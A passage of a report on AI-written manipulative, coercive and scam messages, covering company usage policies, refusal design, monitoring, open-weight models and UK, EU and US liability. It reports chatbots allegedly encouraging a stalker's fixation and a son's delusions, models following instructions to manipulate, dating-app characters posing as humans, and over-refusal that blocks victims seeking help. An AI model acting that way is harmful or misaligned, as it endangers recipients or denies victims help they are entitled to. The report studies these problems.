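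The recipient could also ask for help earlier. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) describes a chatbot for the messaging app LINE that identifies which stage of a romance scam a chat has reached, explains its answer and gives advice. People who consult such a tool probably have some suspicions, which raises the base rate of scams among the chats it checks. Recipients who suspect nothing have little reason to use it.

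Fraud also leaves evidence outside the text. Ma and colleagues linked more than 30% of the scam reports they studied to larger campaigns by shared details such as phone numbers, email addresses and websites. The largest campaign accounted for 3,809 reports. A platform can look for these connections without deciding whether any particular message is manipulative. This method doesn't help detect abuse by a husband who messages only his wife, from a number she has known for years.

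## What AI companies forbid and how they enforce it

A detector can only work on a message that already exists, but the company that runs the model can act earlier because the sender has to ask the model for the text. The company can forbid manipulative and coercive messages in its terms, train the model to refuse to write them, or close the sender's account.

A usage policy sets out what customers may and may not do with a company's models. The latest version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, and the latest version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Google last changed its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) on 17 December 2024. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, now publishes its rules as SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August.

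### The rules on paper

| Company | Manipulation | Harassment | Fraud | Exploiting vulnerable people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bars use to "manipulate or deceive people" | Bars "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" | Bars "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" | Bars use to "exploit people's vulnerabilities" |
| Anthropic | Bars manipulative techniques in products and services | Bars users from trying to "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass" | Bars scams, extortion and phishing, among others | Bars exploiting people by age, disability or "social or economic situation" |
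| Google | No rule that names manipulating people | Bars "harassment, bullying, intimidation, abuse, or the insulting of others" | Bars "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions" | Names only children |
| SpaceXSI | No rule that names manipulating people | Names stalking and doxing (publishing private details), but not harassment | Bars "defrauding" and "scamming" | Names only children |

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers a downloadable model released in April 2025, forbids users to "intentionally deceive or mislead others", including through fraud, or to produce content meant to promote violence or abuse.

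All five companies forbid fraud, including romance-baiting scams. Their policies differ much more on manipulative messages that aren't used to steal anything. OpenAI's rule is the broadest. Read literally, it covers a man who falsely claims to love climbing, but also a woman who placates a controlling partner by lying about where she has been. OpenAI presumably doesn't want to close her account. Enforcing a rule this broad depends on the company's discretion, and customers can't tell from the text how the company will use it.

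Anthropic's rule on manipulation is narrower. It applies to anyone who builds or supports "a product or service" that uses manipulative techniques to impair decisions, so it wouldn't cover a man who sends his sister one guilt-tripping message. Anthropic also forbids abusive practices that exploit individuals, but its examples are all commercial: pyramid schemes, predatory lending and abusive debt collection. His message might still be forbidden as shaming or harassment. Google's rules would cover it only if it counted as abuse or deception. Google's researchers ran the largest of the manipulation experiments described earlier, but its policy for customers predates them and doesn't mention manipulation.

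Some rules written for other purposes also apply to private abuse. OpenAI forbids the "evaluation or classification of individuals based on their social behavior" or personal traits. It probably had governments and businesses in mind, since its examples include social scoring, but the rule also describes the "performance reviews" that abusive partners have produced with ChatGPT. Anthropic has a similar ban on rating people's trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent". That ban may not cover a man who gives the review to his wife, because doing so notifies her.

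The companies also have rules about hiding the use of AI. Google forbids users from claiming that generated content is solely a person's work "in order to deceive". A man who sends his girlfriend AI-generated letters would break that rule if he told her he wrote every word, but not if he said nothing. SpaceXSI's broader rule lists "not being transparent regarding your use of AI" as a violation. Its examples are phishing, fake accounts and passing off the company's services as one's own, so the rule is probably not aimed at people who send AI-written opening lines on dating apps, although its wording covers them.

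Anthropic added a section on deceptive campaigns to its usage policy this autumn. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company already prohibited this activity, but the restrictions were spread across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section covers networks of fake accounts, whether political or commercial, and bots that claim to be human. It would apply to the Chinese studio whose dating apps presented Claude's characters as real people.

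The update drew on misuse that Anthropic had seen in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. Companies write more detailed rules about the abuse they find, and their investigators mostly find organised groups. They are much less likely to add a rule because of an abusive husband with one account.

### Rules for the customer and rules for the model

A usage policy sets rules for customers. Anthropic's applies to everyone who submits requests, including people who use Claude through another company's app. A model can still write text that the policy forbids or refuse a request that it allows. Anthropic tells users that running into one of its automatic blocks "does not by itself indicate a violation".

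Some developers also publish the principles they train their models to follow, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. McGlynn and colleagues object to a sentence in the Model Spec that tells the assistant not to engage in gratuitous abuse, harassment or negativity towards individuals "unless explicitly instructed to do so". They ask whether a user could invoke the exception through role play or creative writing.

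The exception has an innocent use, since some people ask a chatbot to make fun of them. But it doesn't distinguish these users from those who want an insult to send to someone else, who hasn't agreed to be insulted. OpenAI revises the Model Spec often, so the wording may have changed since McGlynn and colleagues published their report in March 2026. OpenAI's current usage policy bans harassment without this exception. If both texts applied, a user who requested an abusive message would violate the usage policy, but the model would be following the Model Spec when it wrote the message.

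McGlynn and colleagues also report that Grok had an instruction to "assume good intent". Companies can change such instructions quickly, and SpaceXSI's August policy, which is addressed to customers, neither repeats nor withdraws this one. The instruction is a sensible starting point because most people who ask for help with a message mean no harm. It becomes dangerous if the model keeps assuming good intent after the user says the recipient told him to stop writing.

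McGlynn and colleagues complain that companies blame users for harmful text that the model should have refused to write. They found that xAI prohibited stalking and harassment without explaining how Grok would identify or block requests that might enable them. Character.AI banned grooming and sexual harassment but had published nothing about how its characters should behave in abusive role play. They call such terms "works of fiction" where violence against women is concerned.

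A company needs a written usage policy before it can fairly close an account, and the sender of a manipulative or coercive message is usually the person most to blame. But a policy does not protect a woman from a stalker who uses the model unless the company enforces it or the model refuses to help him.

### Why a refusal rule is hard to write

Suppose someone asks a model for a letter in which a man tells his former girlfriend that she will be to blame if anything happens to him. The person asking may be a novelist who needs it for a chapter, a police trainer who wants an example, a woman who wants to compare it with a similar letter she has received, or someone who intends to send it that night.

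Refusing to help all four users would protect one recipient but fail the three users with legitimate requests, while helping all four would mean writing the abuser's letter. Asking users about their purpose helps only if they answer honestly. According to Anthropic, for example, the data thief who used Claude Code gave it a false reason for the work.

However, the four people need slightly different things. The novelist needs a letter from one character to another, with details from the plot. The trainer can use an example with notes that explain each tactic. The woman needs an explanation of the letter she already has. Only the abuser needs a text without notes, addressed to a real person and containing facts about her life. An annotated example from a model will satisfy most of the others and be less convenient for him, although he can still delete the notes.

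Companies' policies also allow exceptions for these uses. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, and Anthropic's ban on impersonation exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". Neither exemption includes a way for a model to check whether a user is really a novelist.

*LLM Can Be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersuSafety, a test that gives a model a persuasion task in a simulated conversation, then assesses whether the model refused and which tactics it used. The test covers six unethical topics and 15 unethical strategies. Most of the eight models tested had serious problems, including failing to recognise that a task was harmful.

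A model's refusal rate doesn't show whether it manipulates people in the tasks it accepts, so the two need separate scores. Refusing an openly harmful task is fairly easy, and a model that does so may still accept a harmless-sounding task, such as persuading someone to attend a meeting, and use guilt or false urgency to do it.

The tests by Tan and colleagues, described earlier, use situations closer to private life but did not include the best-known chatbots, and PersuSafety dates from early 2025. Neither is therefore a good guide to how today's most widely used assistants would respond.

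Akbulut and colleagues used a recent model, Gemini 3 Pro, which followed instructions to manipulate people, but their study was not a test of refusal. King notes that the research examined what the model can do and did not test the safeguards around its output, which Google examines separately.

Refusing too many requests also harms people, including victims. A woman who describes threats, stalking and forced sex to ask for help uses many of the same words as a man planning them. The guard that Tan and colleagues built wrongly blocked some victims when it had no information about who was asking. For a woman who has told nobody else, a refusal may seem to confirm that she has said something shameful. If her partner checks her phone, she may also have less time than he does to try again.

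The rules can create this risk. OpenAI forbids users to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" other people's private information without authorisation. A victim who has a model sort two years of her husband's messages into a dated record is doing something close to that. Anthropic forbids compiling dossiers on people "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm", which leaves her free to keep the record. Rules that depend on purpose are harder to enforce, but here only the purpose distinguishes her record from one a stalker might make.

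### Who sees what

A company could apply its rules against manipulative and coercive messages more accurately if it knew who the recipient was and what had happened between the recipient and the sender. It usually doesn't know this, because the evidence is split among several parties.

| Party | Usually sees | Usually doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | The sender's requests and the model's drafts | The message as sent, and the history of the relationship |
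| Messaging service | Which accounts are in contact and when; the text too, if it is not encrypted | The requests to the model |
| Recipient | The messages and how the sender behaves | The requests, and whether the sender used a model |
| Bank | The payment | Most of the conversation |

End-to-end encryption means that only the people in a conversation can read it, so a service such as WhatsApp can't see the text of the messages it carries. Norton's *Is Meta AI safe?* explains that chats with Meta's assistant in WhatsApp and Messenger lack this protection, and that some staff, contractors and machines at Meta may be able to view them. If a man drafts a threat with the assistant and then sends it to his wife in an encrypted chat, Meta may be able to read the draft but not the message.

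The division is less strict in scams, because workers in the compounds pasted their targets' replies into ChatGPT for translation, which let OpenAI read both sides of some conversations. A jealous husband may also paste in his wife's messages for analysis. The company then has messages from a woman who never agreed to its terms, but it still has only her husband's account of the marriage.

Intermediaries can hide even the sender's identity from a model company. The Telegram bot marketed for romance scams offered several companies' models to thousands of users. With a bot like that, a model company can see the operator's account and the requests, but it can't identify the people making them. OpenAI now requires services to get its approval before giving others direct access to its models, and Anthropic forbids reselling access to Claude without authorisation. Neither rule stops a determined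 operator, but each gives the company grounds to close the operator's account without proving that any particular message was part of a scam.

### Tips, bans and shared information

OpenAI's investigation of the Poipet network shows how companies can combine evidence from different services. OpenAI says the investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp but has not published what the lead contained. A messaging service can see that a group of accounts is contacting many strangers even if it can't read their encrypted messages, and recipients can report chats to it. OpenAI could then look for matching activity in ChatGPT. It banned the accounts, shared further signs of the network with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return.

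After the data thefts, Anthropic likewise banned the accounts involved and shared technical indicators with partners. These are traces, such as an internet address, that another company can look up in its own records. Anthropic also began developing a classifier for that kind of activity, so that one discovered case could help find others. In a separate case, in which North Korean workers obtained remote jobs by fraud, Anthropic found many of the accounts through public reporting and private exchanges of information.

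In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. The total includes propaganda and hacking as well as scams. It counts only networks that OpenAI chose to report, so readers can learn little from it about how many individual customers lost their accounts, or why.

Companies now reveal more about enforcement than they used to. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported that all ten leading developers in a 2023 survey published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. Anthropic now lists its possible responses, which range from a warning to termination and include slower or limited access. OpenAI and Google let users appeal. Google's help page on enforcement,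 *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, says that repeated violations can lead to restrictions on a person's whole Google account, which for many people includes their email.

The policies give no figures for how often a company acts against someone who is harassing one person. Google's policy forbids harassment. Its help page gives a partial list of the misuse that its automated systems and reviewers look for, which includes fraud, invasions of privacy and child abuse but not harassment.

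The usual reporting tools also appear on the sender's screen, where recipients can't use them. Grok's users can report a response from a menu beside it, and Claude's users can press a thumbs-down button. A woman who suspects that her former husband uses a chatbot to write to her has no conversation to report and may not know which company to contact.

A ban does more damage to a scam network than to an abuser. The network loses saved work and perhaps many linked accounts, and it can lose more if the company warns other companies. An abuser needs only one account and can open another with a different company in a few minutes, and investigators have no wider network to trace. Banning him may still be worthwhile if the chatbot has been encouraging a fixation, as ChatGPT allegedly did for Brett Dadig, because he then loses that encouragement as well as help with drafting.

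### Monitoring and privacy

McGlynn and colleagues conclude that some companies don't proactively search for violations of their policies, and a technology worker told them that chatbot inputs were scanned only for child abuse material. If a company scans for nothing else, its ban on harassment is enforced only when the model refuses or somebody complains. This is one person's account, however, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say that they monitor for other violations too.

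OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that the company acts when it detects that someone may be using its tools to plan or carry out violence, and that it may revoke the person's access. In the Florida case described earlier, OpenAI reportedly also alerted the FBI.

The argument for AI companies reviewing more conversations is that they may be the only outsiders with evidence of what a sender intends. An abuser who sends calm, reasonable messages may have told the chatbot exactly how he wants them to affect his victim. Her friends can't see what he told it, and neither can the police unless they obtain his records.

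However, people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and a system that searches for signs of coercion would concentrate on their most intimate conversations. It would flag victims as well as abusers. Abusive requests are probably rare, so most of the alarms could be false, and each flagged conversation sent to a human reviewer would expose someone's private life. A victim who learned that staff might read her conversation could decide not to ask for help.

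Scanning private messages would be even more intrusive. It would require messaging services to weaken encryption or inspect messages on people's phones, and victims rely on the privacy of their messages to plan an escape.

How a company responds to suspected misuse matters as much as how widely it monitors conversations. If an automatic check only changes the model's next answer, so that the model declines to write the message and asks what the recipient has said she wants, nobody else has to read the conversation. A false alarm then means that the user is asked an unnecessary question. The company would need much better evidence to call the police.

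Companies could also make more use of complaints from recipients. A recipient can supply evidence missing from the sender's requests to the model, such as a protection order or her last three messages telling the sender to stop. The company could then examine one account instead of searching millions. The woman suing OpenAI in California alleges that it had repeated warnings about her former partner and failed to restrict him. If she is right, OpenAI could have acted without more monitoring. Companies would have to check complaints, because abusers could file false ones to get their victims' accounts closed, but they already have to weigh evidence when banned users appeal.

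### Safety frameworks

Usage policies cover what customers do with a model after its release. The largest developers also have safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test a model for and what they will do if it has them. These frameworks mostly concern catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and companies disagree about whether the frameworks should also cover manipulation.

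King describes an "exploratory" threshold for harmful manipulation in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. It is meant to identify models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour "in direct human-AI interactions" in ways that could lead to severe harm. Google bases its tests for this threshold on the methods from the nine experiments described earlier, and has applied those methods to Gemini 3 Pro. It has also released the materials so that others can repeat the experiments.

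The phrase "direct human-AI interactions" excludes much of what senders do. If a man copies a model's text into a message to his former girlfriend, she is interacting with him, not the model. The dating studio's characters are covered, because the users were talking to Claude. The requirement of severe harm excludes further cases, since one ruined marriage is unlikely to count as severe on the scale such frameworks address. A model could therefore pass the test and still be very good at writing threats for an individual to send.

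*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported in April 2025 that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The company planned to deal with persuasion through its terms of use and by monitoring how people used its models after release. In its current usage policy, which is consistent with that plan, OpenAI forbids manipulation, political campaigning and election interference, and says that it monitors for violations.

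There is a reasonable argument for this approach. The experiments suggest that a model persuades mostly through conversation and relevant facts, which also make it useful, so a company can't easily remove its ability to persuade before release. The harm also depends largely on who uses the model and on whom. But monitoring works best against networks that leave many traces. To catch a private sender, the company has to recognise his purpose from his requests, and he may never state it. Testing before release wouldn't reveal his purpose either, but it could show whether a new model is more willing than the last one to write what he asks for.

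### Open-weight models

None of these measures works against people who run open-weight models on their own computers, because they have no account for a company to monitor or close.

Meta's licence for Llama 4 prohibits certain uses of the model. Meta asks people to report violations by email, but someone has to discover a violation before they can report it, and recipients of manipulative messages rarely can.

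Meta's newer open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, comes with fewer conditions. Meta designed it to run locally and released it on 10 August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). This standard open-source licence doesn't limit what people use the model for. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed it as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Programmers have good reasons to prefer a simple licence that many other projects share. The change removes little protection for people who receive manipulative messages, because Meta could hardly enforce the old rules on models running on other people's computers.

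Local models have privacy benefits, which Hugging Face lists among the reasons to use this one. A victim may prefer a model that sends nothing to a company, if her partner can't open her computer. A lawyer can use one to sort a client's messages without uploading them.

A manipulative private message also doesn't require a very capable model. The documented abusers did not need the strongest system available, and a sender can rewrite a weak draft himself. Better safeguards on the best commercial models will therefore do less to prevent these messages than to prevent, say, attempts to hack a bank.

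The scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed all used ChatGPT, although they could have downloaded a model instead. ChatGPT was fluent, needed no special hardware and had a free version. As long as senders use commercial services for convenience, companies can refuse their requests, ban them and warn each other about them. If a sender switches to a local model, the record of his requests stays on his own machine, where only a police search is likely to find it.

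## Who is liable under the law

A sender who commits a crime with a model's help is as guilty as one who writes the message himself. In England and Wales, a romance scammer commits fraud when he dishonestly makes a false statement to gain money, and an extortionist commits blackmail when he makes an unwarranted demand with menaces. Neither offence depends on who drafted the message. American prosecutors likewise charged James Florence and Brett Dadig under ordinary stalking laws.

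McGlynn and colleagues set out the English offences of harassment and stalking. Harassment of a single victim requires a course of conduct on at least two occasions. The sender is guilty if he ought to have known that it amounted to harassment, so he can't excuse himself by saying the model chose the words. The statutory examples of stalking include publishing material that purports to come from the victim, which is close to what Florence's chatbots did. The maximum sentence is six months for basic harassment and ten years if the victim repeatedly fears violence, even without an explicit threat.

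### The coercive-control offence

Under section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, prosecutors in England and Wales must prove four things:

- The defendant repeatedly or continuously behaved towards the victim in a controlling or coercive way.
- The two were personally connected at the time, for example as spouses, partners or relatives.
- The behaviour had a serious effect on the victim.
- The defendant knew or ought to have known that it would.

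A serious effect means the victim feared violence on at least two occasions, or suffered alarm or distress that substantially disrupted her daily life. The maximum sentence is five years. Under the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, a defendant who acted reasonably and in the victim's best interests has a defence, unless they made the victim fear violence.

Surviving Economic Abuse's *Controlling or coercive behaviour legislation* explains that an amendment extended the offence to cover abuse after separation, when an abuser depends most on written messages. *Controlling and Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship* (Odysseos, 2023) dates the change in the definition of "personally connected" to 5 April 2023.

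A law about single messages would miss much of this conduct. The Malicious Communications Act 1988, for example, covers a message that is indecent or grossly offensive and that the sender meant to cause distress. "Text me when you get home" is not indecent or grossly offensive. Under section 76, a jury can also hear about the shouting that followed the last unanswered text. The jury does not have to decide whether one tearful apology was sincere if the rest of the year shows what the defendant was doing. Because section 76 requires a pattern, it also protects people who send a single guilt-tripping message in a bad week.

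The disadvantage is that someone has to prove the pattern. Calm messages drafted by a model are weaker evidence, but a man's requests to the model may make up for this. If he typed out how he wanted his wife to feel, he can hardly claim that he didn't foresee the effect.

### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain practices since February 2025. The ban in Article 5(1)(a) has several elements, all of which must be present. The table shows how they apply to a man who uses a general-purpose chatbot to write messages pressing his former partner to come back.

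| Element | Applied to his messages |
|---|---|
| Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system | Present: the company supplies the chatbot and he uses it |
| The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable: the model writes the text, but he chooses and sends it |
| The aim or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision | Possible if he deceives her; doubtful if she understands the pressure and gives in out of fear |
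| She takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken | Present if the messages bring her back |
| This causes significant harm to her or someone else, or is reasonably likely to | Depends on what happens to her, or probably would |

The third element fits deception better than coercion, because a woman who returns out of fear may be fully informed and choosing between two bad options.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but does not require a manipulative technique. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission gives the example of scams aimed at older people with reduced cognitive capacity. The Commission does not count loneliness as such a vulnerability, because anyone can be lonely,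 but exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). Many victims of romance scams would therefore have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

The Commission counts physical, psychological and financial harm, and considers how severe and lasting the harm is and how vulnerable the victim was. The harm threshold keeps ordinary advertising and flirtation out of the ban, but it also excludes manipulation that damages someone's reasoning and does little other harm.

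The Commission expects providers not to market systems that are reasonably likely to manipulate people in a prohibited way, or that others are reasonably likely to use to do so. Providers should put effective safeguards in place against foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate. If a company had reasonable safeguards and its model still wrote one manipulative letter, the company would probably not be breaking the law. The seller of the Telegram bot marketed for romance scams would have a much weaker defence.

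The EU AI Act may not apply to the person who sends the messages, because its definition of a "deployer" excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional activity. A scam compound could not use that exception. An abusive husband might, but he is still subject to ordinary criminal law.

Fines under Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The recipient can complain to a national authority but receives none of the money. The EU's revised product liability directive may be more useful, since it covers software and lets any injured person claim compensation, including for medically recognised psychological harm. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and does not cover lost savings. McGlynn and colleagues note that the directive does not apply in Britain, where product liability law still seems limited to physical products.

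### The provider under English law

A provider can be an accessory to its user's crime if it intended to assist or encourage the crime and knew the crime's essential elements. Prosecutors do not have to show that the user would have failed without the help. If a company builds a chatbot specifically for stalking, the design may be enough to prove intent. Intent is much harder to prove against the maker of a general chatbot.

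McGlynn and colleagues construct a possible case against a company that learns many users are getting personalised advice on stalking and does nothing. English courts have held that someone who creates a danger must take reasonable steps to counteract it, and that failing to act can count as assistance. Courts can also find intention where a person foresaw a result as virtually certain. The company would have to know only the type of crime, not the details.

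This argument may be too broad. A telephone company can be virtually certain that some customers will use its network to harass people, but nobody treats it as their accomplice. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if the AI company had ignored a specific failure it could have fixed, or repeated warnings about one user.

Separate offences of encouraging or assisting crime apply even if the user never carries out the plan. To be guilty of one, the company must at least have believed, not merely suspected, that a user would commit that type of crime with the chatbot's help.

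A recipient can sue the sender for harassment or misuse of private information, but the sender may have no money to pay damages. To hold the model's provider jointly liable, the recipient generally has to show that the provider shared the sender's purpose or meant to bring about the wrongful act. A provider that deliberately ignores signs of wrongdoing can be treated as knowing about it.

Negligence doesn't require intention, but English courts have not yet decided whether chatbot companies owe a duty of care to people their users harm. The companies could compare themselves to knife manufacturers, who owe no such duty to stabbing victims. McGlynn and colleagues suggest comparing them to a defendant who was held liable for leaving horses unattended in a busy street. The recipient of the messages would also have to prove that she would not have been harmed without the chatbot, which is difficult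 if the user was already stalking her. xAI's terms make users responsible for Grok's output and require them to cover the company's losses, but the terms don't bind a recipient who never accepted them.

### Gaps in the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain internet services to protect British users from illegal content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue, but doesn't investigate individual complaints.

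According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that lets users talk only to it, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and doesn't generate pornography. The Act can also cover only part of a chatbot's output. McGlynn and colleagues explain that when ChatGPT answers with results from a search engine, the Act applies to those results but not to text from the model itself. The Act therefore wouldn't normally cover a love letter or a threat drafted by the model.

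### The proposed offence of dangerous deployment

McGlynn and colleagues propose a new offence to avoid the problem of proving intent. A person or company would commit it by making available a chatbot with a substantial risk of generating certain harmful content, unless they had taken all reasonable steps to reduce the risk. Pre-deployment testing, enforcement of the company's policies and later repairs would count as evidence of such steps. The maximum sentence would be five years, and victims could also sue.

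The draft covers content that contributes to serious harm, but only harm to "a user of the service". People who receive a user's messages would instead depend on a clause about content that helps a user commit a priority offence. Priority offences are crimes listed in the Online Safety Act, including fraud, stalking and coercive control.

That clause is very broad. Any chatbot with millions of users will almost certainly help one of them commit fraud at some point, even if it only corrects the spelling in a message. Nearly every general chatbot would therefore count as "dangerous", and its maker's guilt would depend entirely on what a court considered reasonable. McGlynn and colleagues compare their proposal to the offence of failing to prevent bribery, which also has a defence for companies with adequate procedures. But a company commits that offence only if someone has paid or offered a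 bribe, whereas the proposed offence doesn't require any harm to have occurred.

McGlynn and colleagues' proposal is also inconsistent about the burden of proof. They explain that a company would only have to produce enough evidence of its precautions, after which prosecutors would have to disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. But their draft requires the defendant to "prove" the defence. The difference matters because a conviction could lead to prison, though redrafting could settle it.

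To protect themselves from prosecution, companies might also refuse more requests from victims. Emma Pickering of Refuge told McGlynn and colleagues that a chatbot may refuse to explain how to stalk someone but give similar information to a person who says she is being stalked and needs a safety plan. A cautious company might refuse both requests. Open-weight models raise another problem, because the draft treats deployment as continuing for as long as a chatbot is available, and a developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

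These objections are reasons for a narrower offence, perhaps limited to companies that ignore a known and serious failure. They don't justify the present gap in the law, which can leave a company safer from prosecution if its managers never find out how people use its chatbot.

### What Parliament has changed

Parliament came close to creating a different chatbot offence. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* reports that on 18 March 2026 the House of Lords approved amendments to criminalise developing or supplying a chatbot that produces certain content. This offence required the chatbot to have produced the content, which the offence proposed by McGlynn and colleagues does not. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records that on 16 April the Lords voted 121 to 115 not to insist on the amendments.

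The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* instead gives ministers a power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services, to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI to commit or facilitate priority offences. The second purpose matters to recipients because a message can be part of a crime even if its text is legal. But the power imposes no duties on chatbot companies until ministers make regulations, and ministers did not have to report on their progress until the end of 2026. The government opened a seven-week consultation on 8 December, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

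When McGlynn and colleagues wrote their report, prosecutors generally had to find a guilty person senior enough to be a company's "directing mind and will" before they could convict the company. Since 29 June 2026, an organisation has been guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within the scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in managing a substantial part of the organisation's activities, which could include the head of a large product division.

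Prosecutors still have to prove that this manager had the required intention or belief. The rule also excludes some offences committed entirely abroad, which could protect American companies whose managers make their decisions in California.

### Suits in the United States

At least two American lawsuits concern people harmed by a chatbot's user. One is the California stalking case described earlier, in which a woman says OpenAI ignored her warnings about her former partner. In another, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced her son's paranoid delusions about her before he killed her and himself. No American court appears to have decided whether a chatbot company owes a duty to such victims.

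The better-known suits concern harm to users. The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI, and the parents of Sewell Setzer sued Character.AI, after their teenage sons died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the Setzer case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

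Even a victory for those parents would not settle whether companies are liable to recipients. A user's family can argue that a company gave him a defective product or failed to warn him, but a recipient may never have used the product, and another person chose to harm her. McGlynn and colleagues note that AI safety laws in states such as Utah and California often give users a right to sue, which may not help non-users.

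American courts don't usually hold one party responsible for failing to control another unless the two have a special relationship. In the Tarasoff case of 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist may have a duty to protect an identifiable person whom a patient threatens. A woman who had sent a company her stalker's name and evidence of his threats could argue that the company was in a position similar to the therapist's. The company could reply that a therapist knows and treats each patient, while it provides software to hundreds of millions of strangers.
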